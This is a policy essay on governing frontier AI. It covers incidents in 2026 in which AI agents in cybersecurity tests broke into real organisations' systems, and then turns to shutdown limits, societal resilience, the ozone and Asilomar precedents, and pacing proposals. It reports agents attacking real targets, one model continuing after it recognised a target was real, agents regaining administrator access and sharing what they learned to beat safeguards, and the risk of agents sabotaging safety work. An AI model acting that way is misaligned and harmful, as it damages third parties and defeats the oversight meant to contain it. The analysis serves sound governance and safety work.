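OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a model broke into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a check of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

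| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer noticed | How those affected found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Through their own monitoring |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic began contacting them on 27 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | July | Google told them, on a date it has not made public |
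| OpenAI agents at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |

Anthropic blames the incidents mainly on a faulty test set-up. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. The models therefore mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic sensibly warns against inferring a trend from three incidents.

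Google's model made the same mistake during a test by Irregular. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's claim that the model stopped its attacks on its own in all three cases. By then, it had already entered the companies' systems. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce this because its safety checks had worked as intended. Meta also disclosed a breach, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack.

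Irregular told all four companies in late July that they had the same problem, but the companies disclosed it separately. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that seven weeks passed between the first disclosure and the last, which was Google's. A joint announcement in July would have let other companies that run such tests check for the fault much sooner.

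The Medicare case shows how long a victim can remain unaware of a breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government papers to show that twelve weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, including more than four weeks after the company had logged the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now thinks it should inform people even when its information is incomplete. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

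OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In these cases, the companies eventually searched their records of what their agents had done and contacted the victims, which a criminal using the same abilities would not do.

### Shutdown and recall

A developer can shut down a model on its own servers by stopping the programs that run it and locking away the weights. To do this, the developer needs a complete list of the copies, someone with the authority to act, and a willingness to lose the work. Even OpenAI had trouble finding every copy. By 23 July, staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents, they found another version still in use.

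Shutting down a model does not undo its effects. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore also had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

None of this is possible with a published or stolen model, because each holder has a complete copy that runs without the developer's servers. Suppose 1,000 people have the weights and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them. About ten copies would survive on average, and the chance of eliminating every copy would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The people most likely to ignore the order are also the most likely to misuse the model. California's proposed shutdown power would have the same limit once the weights were public.

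A much smaller release in the Anthropic incidents shows how quickly this happens. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

A recall can still reduce harm by removing a model from popular websites and law-abiding businesses. Large models also need expensive chips, and companies that rent out computing power could refuse to run a banned model. Goemans and colleagues discuss this kind of control as "cloud governance". It would be much less effective against a government with its own data centres or a model small enough to run on a few machines.

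### How quickly everyone can get the ability

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, other developers will usually reach the same level, and some will publish their models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best restricted ones by about four months. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks. The gap changes over time, and a theft would close it immediately.

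Falling costs help other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Letting a model run longer narrows the gap further. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a model with about 4 billion parameters perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

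Restricting a model mainly gives defenders time to prepare. At the early pace of repairs under Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers could fix about 260 flaws in four months and 450 in seven, far fewer than Anthropic had already reported to them. The added safety is therefore limited, and depends on how much work defenders do before the restriction stops mattering.

Companies can give defenders more time to prepare by telling them about a new ability when they discover it, rather than when they release the model. If a company uses the model internally for three months before release, a four-month gap would become seven months. This would help only defenders who receive the warning and have staff who can act on it.

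### Avoid, defend, remedy

Restrictions eventually fail or expire, so governments also need to limit the harm that a widely available capability can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this building societal resilience. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Refusal training and restricted access work on the first two stages. Adaptation works on the later ones, taking the level of capability and its spread as given.

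Society can adapt to a dangerous capability in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if one succeeds. If the expected damage is the number of attempts × the chance that each succeeds × the loss from a success, then halving all three reduces it to an eighth, so none of the measures has to work perfectly. The table applies this to the threats that matter most for collapse.

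| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Improve ventilation, store good masks | Make vaccines and treatments quickly |
| Attacks on software | Trace and prosecute attackers | Find and repair flaws first | Keep separate backups and practise restoring them |
| Attacks on power and water | Keep critical controls off the internet | Separate networks so that one break-in does not spread | Run equipment by hand, practise restarting the grid |

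If infections in a pandemic double every four days, health authorities that detect the outbreak 20 days earlier will face about 1/32 as many infections. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile but incomplete, because a determined buyer may need only one supplier that does not screen.

Manual operation has worked in at least one attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by switching equipment back on by hand at substations. Such measures also help prevent one failure from causing others. In the simple model of spreading failures described earlier, in which each failed system brings down r others on average, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average total from ten failures to five.

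Some of these measures require much less foresight than others. A hospital generator works whether a storm, a hacker or an ability that nobody had imagined has cut the power. Screening DNA orders helps only if somebody has recognised the threat and knows which sequences to look for. The adaptation cycle that Bernardi and colleagues recommend still begins by identifying and forecasting risks. But remedies depend mostly on what people need to survive, and governments know those needs much better than they know what the next model will be able to do. Spare power, stored food and practised repair crews are therefore a safer investment against an unforeseen kind of threat than defences designed for one form of attack.

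Resilience measures take years to build. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Many of the benefits also go to people who don't pay for them. A water company that trains staff to work without computers bears the whole cost, while its customers and the local hospital gain the most.

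### Opponents that adapt

Resilience is most reliable against hazards that do not respond to it, such as floods. A capable AI agent, however, might search for backup systems such as a hospital's second generator. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for about a day after testing resumed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

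Suppose a system has three independent safeguards, and a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each. An attacker that must pass all three in one attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if it can work on them one at a time and keep what it learns, its chance of passing all three with m attempts at each is (1 − 0.99ᵐ)³, or about 25% with 100 attempts at each. OpenAI's agents had this advantage because they could share discoveries on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others.

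If defenders stop the attack after ten attempts at each safeguard, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 0.09% under the same formula. Failed attempts often leave traces, so a defender who notices them quickly can change the safeguards before the attacker has learned much. This works only if somebody responds within minutes or hours, but OpenAI took weeks to understand the early signs, and some victims noticed nothing for months.

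Equipment run by hand gives remote attackers less to probe, but they can still deceive its operators. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Other agents rejected the idea, but a criminal's agents might not.

Resilience also offers less protection against the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it depends on abilities that people could lose in the process. A power company that has not practised manual operation for ten years may no longer have anyone who can do it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automated decisions in high-stakes fields until the systems prove trustworthy, and letting government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. An agency could remove them only while it still had people who could do the work.

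## What would anticipatory governance require?

Anticipatory governance aims to manage a technology while people can still change it, whereas spare generators and stored food limit the harm that an existing capability can do. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea at Arizona State University, largely for nanotechnology. In *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013), he defines it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". That condition reflects Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do.

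Guston wants societies to get better at foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working through several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Engagement means that the public deliberates about a technology before its design is settled. Integration brings social scientists and humanities researchers into the laboratory, so that engineers hear questions about consequences while they can still change their plans. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are a limited form of integration. Engagement is less common, and most hospital managers and grid engineers learn what a new model can do when the public does.

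None of this gives anyone the power to stop a project. Guston accepts in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* that his approach may not fully solve the problem of governing technology. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds regulation and international cooperation in its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The framework has five elements, and the table lists a duty that each could create for frontier AI.

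| OECD element | A possible duty for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Guiding values | Legislators state which harms no developer may risk, and how small the chance must be |
| Foresight and technology assessment | A public body forecasts abilities, tests unreleased models and publishes its record of hits and misses |
| Engagement | Developers warn hospitals, utilities and banks when they discover a dangerous ability |
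| Agile and adaptive regulation | Regulators review thresholds every few months and can change them without a new law |
| International cooperation | Governments share incident reports and agree on common limits |

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. In March 1985, about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

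Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Atmospheric models had predicted a much smaller and more gradual loss, because they left out reactions on the surface of polar clouds. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Scientists had foreseen the harm eleven years earlier, but its size, location and mechanism surprised them.

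Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The original treaty only required countries to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. The treaty worked because members had to review the limits regularly against new science, and a large majority could tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, without each country ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and scientists expect the hole to recover in about 2066.

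Adding a new chemical to the treaty is harder because each country has to ratify an amendment. An AI treaty with the same design could respond quickly to a listed ability that arrived early, but only slowly to one that nobody had listed.

Because of the Vienna Convention, negotiators also had a forum ready when the ozone hole appeared. Wiblin recommends similar preparation for AI. He thinks a shocking incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and wants people to draft good laws before one happens, while they have time to think.

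### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other researchers asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments, and biologists largely did. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and participants advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than feared.

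No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but the precautions may not be the reason, since the danger may have been small all along. Asilomar is better evidence that a research community can stop, agree on rules and start again within a year than that the rules prevented harm.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off the agenda. A 1972 treaty already banned them, but it provided for no inspections and failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then built a huge secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Voluntary restraint did work among scientists who relied on public grants and read each other's papers.

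### Where AI is different

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few large producers | A fairly small research community | A few companies at the frontier, many more within months |
| Speed | Damage built up over decades | New methods spread over years | Some abilities double within months |
| Military value | Little | High, but off the agenda | High |
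| Substitutes | Available within several years | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | None that keeps the useful skill and removes the dangerous one |

The two are most similar in their small number of actors. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they buy their chips from a handful of suppliers. But an open-weight model usually matches its capabilities within months, and after that there is no practical limit on how many people can have them.

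The lack of substitutes makes agreement harder. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the replacements. An AI company cannot offer a model that repairs software very well but cannot help anyone attack it.

### Seven requirements

Outsiders need access to models before release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents working inside a company could sabotage safety research or set up an unauthorised copy of a model there. An inspection on the day of release would come too late to prevent either.

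Somebody also has to watch for abilities that aren't on any list. The NASA satellite had the right data, but its software treated a surprising result as a mistake. AI evaluators need a place to report odd results and staff whose job is to investigate them, including those that no test was designed to find.

Those staff can achieve little unless a regulator has authority to act on partial evidence. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol based on a good theory of ozone depletion and an ozone hole that scientists had not yet explained. A regulator could similarly impose a short hold when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and would need stronger evidence to extend it.

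Governments have to respond to an AI ability in less time than the ability takes to double. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Governments took 28 months from the report of the Antarctic ozone hole to sign a treaty, which was fast for diplomacy, but an ability that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold in that time.

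Since legislators are slow, rules should tighten automatically. If better methods halve the computing power needed for an ability every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering models with that ability, and a law could set that schedule from the start. A permit to train larger models could also expire unless the developer passes a new test, so that the developer has to wait if an overworked regulator doesn't respond.

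Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators can keep thresholds for models up to date. They propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead, as American law regulates banks and insurers. This would cover systems that combine several models, but a regulator would still need to decide which findings should stop a company's work.

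Evaluators must be independent of developers. The scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole did not need permission to publish from DuPont, which made the chemicals that caused it. California would come closer to that independence if it assigned evaluators to companies, as its report suggests, and paid them from a levy on the industry.

Finally, states need an agreement they can verify. CFCs are unusually easy to police because they mix into the air. In 2018 scientists analysing air samples reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run can't be detected this way, so inspectors would have to track chips, electricity and data centres.

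### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction.

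Berg and his colleagues stopped their own experiments, whereas the AI employees asked for a way to slow down later. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how two companies can both end up racing even if they would both prefer to slow down together, because each gains an advantage by racing whatever the other does.

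Verification would change this. If a company could detect a rival's cheating within a month, the rival would gain about a month's lead before the company responded. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). The letter is therefore right that verification is missing, but it sets no threshold, deadline or trigger, so it meets none of the seven requirements.

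An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, is more specific about the trigger. It suggests that a developer should pause some of its research whenever one of its models fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Other developers would be notified and pause similar work until adequate safeguards were ready.

An agreement between competitors to develop AI more slowly could be illegal in the United States without the government's help. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat it as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the law firm advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek new legislation.

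### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, proposes embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

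In November Amodei added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan site.

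These principles cover access to unreleased models well, and a government that could block unsafe ones would have some authority to act. The speed limit also doesn't depend on a list of abilities, which is an advantage. But it limits the number of generations, not how much better each one is. A 60-day wait would allow six generations a year, and if each doubled some ability, that ability would improve 64-fold. A 90-day wait would allow four generations and a 16-fold improvement, still twice the eightfold yearly growth that a four-month doubling time gives. Training also takes time, so real growth would be slower, but the wait alone might not keep progress to its present pace.

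The fifth principle could fill that gap. Common Dreams describes it as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. It would need an independent body to set numerical thresholds. Zvi worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based partly on perplexity (how well a model predicts text), until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify the first limit or a date. This limit would not depend on naming dangerous abilities either. However, post-training and better tools could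 make a model much better at hacking without improving the base model's perplexity.

Elon Musk supports pacing AI development but expects research to continue. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would help limit misuse by the public, but not the risks of using a model inside the company.

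### Limits on computing power for AI research

A government could instead limit the computing power that companies use to automate AI research, as the report to California's governor recommended in November. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes waiting until automated research passes a danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

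How much a limit slows progress depends on whether it restricts the amount of computing power or its growth. Suppose a company's research computing doubles every six months and a regulator makes it give up half. The company falls back by six months, but if its computing power keeps doubling at the same rate, it then advances as fast as before. To slow progress for longer, the regulator would also have to limit growth.

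This kind of limit would also cover unlisted abilities, and inspectors can count chips more easily than measure intelligence. But they would need detailed access to company records to tell a research experiment from ordinary work for customers.

### Would China take the lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown is less likely to let Chinese companies overtake than opponents of a slowdown usually claim. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from leaks. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from.

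ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The argument is persuasive for short delays but weaker for a pause of several years, during which China could find its own methods. It also depends on keeping American models secure. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing their weights. If so, delaying public release would not keep much from China.

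In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two presidents cannot use a hotline to share incidents that neither has heard about, and OpenAI took more than four weeks after logging the Medicare breach to tell the Australian agency.

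Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement addresses one dangerous use of AI, but neither government announced inspections or limits on AI training. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

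Those restrictions may preserve the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down. They also encourage China to make its own chips, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they could still buy. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, in its account of a 2024 report, describes one proposal for verification, a global registry that gives every AI chip a unique identifier. The registry would be much harder to run if China had a separate supply chain.

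Inspections would also have to be frequent. If inspectors visited a random 20% of declared data centres each month, they would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of visiting the one hosting a secret three-month training run while it was under way. If they visited 50% each month, the chance would be about 88%. They would have no chance of visiting a data centre that a government had not declared.

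### Who would hold the brake?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the cost of frontier rules. A commentary reposted by SoylentNews says that some of the companies whose staff signed the July letter had worked to soften the EU's AI Act.

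Regulatory capture is a real risk, especially for an industry-funded standards body like the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July. But DuPont also stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, and it was still a good treaty. A rule shouldn't be rejected just because a company would benefit from it, though the company's interest is a reason to have someone else write the rule.

A strong regulator could also abuse its power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who would control it. The 2024 report on chips acknowledges a similar danger, that powerful actors might use government control of computing "for their own ends". It also discusses switches that could disable chips remotely, and a criminal might take over those switches.

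One way to limit a regulator's power is to divide it, so that one body tests models, another issues orders and a court reviews them. This usually causes delay, which a regulator could avoid by stopping the activity before the court's review, provided the order expires within weeks unless the court extends it. These limits would not restrain a government that ignores its courts, and people who fear such a government have a good reason to prefer narrow powers.

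### False alarms and lost benefits

Even a good test will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about five in six alarms are false. Companies would soon resent such a test, and officials might start to ignore it.

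If the flagged models took a second, independent test of equal quality, about 16 dangerous and 10 harmless ones would fail again, so most of the remaining alarms would be real. The regulator could impose a hold of a few days after the first failure and a longer one after the second. But requiring both failures would miss about four of the 20 dangerous models, compared with two for the first test alone. The second test would also add much less if a model could recognise both.

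Delay can also cause deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a six-month delay held up treatments that would save a million people a year, about 500,000 people would die as a result. The delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by more than about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600.

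Nobody knows whether a given delay would achieve that. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They recommend preparations that would be worth having anyway, such as better verification technology and a stronger ability to recover from disruption. The downsides of a delay also depend on what it stops. If companies waited to build new models, for example, doctors could keep finding uses for existing ones.
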